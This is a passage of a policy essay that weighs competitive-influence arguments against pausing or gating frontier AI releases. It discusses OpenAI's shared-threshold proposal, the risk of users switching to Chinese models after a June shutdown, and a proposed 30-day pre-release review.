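The argument for matching a rival's release is more persuasive when it is about influence than about revenue. A careful company that falls behind may have less money for safety research and less say in what becomes normal practice. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, adds that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

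The argument that a developer must match its rivals' releases to keep its influence could justify almost any expansion, because there is always some influence to lose. A company that releases whenever its rivals do also achieves little with that influence. A developer that relies on this argument should name an expansion it would refuse even if every competitor went ahead.

The events of 2026 suggest that a leading company can show some restraint and remain among the leaders. In August, OpenAI said it had paused two weeks of training meant to prepare models for deployment and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Altman acknowledged in September that focusing on safety would have drawbacks but thought them worth accepting to maintain confidence in US companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's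 *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). OpenAI was still among the leaders when it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Moonshot accepted a score nearly ten points lower on a hacking test and still had the leading downloadable model.

Neither example shows that a company could hold back for a year without serious losses. OpenAI's November post proposes shared limits, under which developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each threshold. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company argues that a lab can lose ground by holding back alone, but does not specify the first threshold or the evidence needed to pass it. Even so, a shared rule would address the problem better than expanding deployment would.

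### Would users turn to Chinese models?

A shared American rule would not bind Chinese developers. Rasser argues that every unpredictable pause in access to American models risks pushing businesses and governments towards Chinese ones, which are cheaper and close to the frontier. Rasser considers the spread of American AI at least as important to the country's competitiveness as having the best model, because widespread use also brings influence over technical standards.

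The argument is strongest for a sudden shutdown like the one in June. A business that loses a model overnight has reason to prefer one it can download, since no government can switch that off. The argument is much weaker for a hold on expansion, because existing customers keep the models they have. Even in June, Anthropic's other models stayed available. If a weaker Chinese model can do a customer's work, the American developer's current public model probably can too. The customer might still switch because the Chinese model is cheaper, but releasing a more advanced and probably more expensive American model would not prevent that.

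Rasser gives no figures for how many users switched. A useful test would compare how much Anthropic's and OpenAI's customers used Chinese models before, during and after the June shutdown. If only Anthropic's customers switched, and they stayed with the Chinese models after Fable returned, that would be good evidence for the claim.

Rasser wants a 30-day review before release, with outside validation and written findings, and does not conclude that the United States should expand access faster. Businesses can plan around a scheduled review, and much of it could run alongside the tests that developers already do. Rasser also thinks certification could help American companies sell abroad, much as FedRAMP, a standard security authorisation, helped cloud providers sell to US agencies. On this view, Chinese competition is a reason to make holds short and predictable, but not to skip them.
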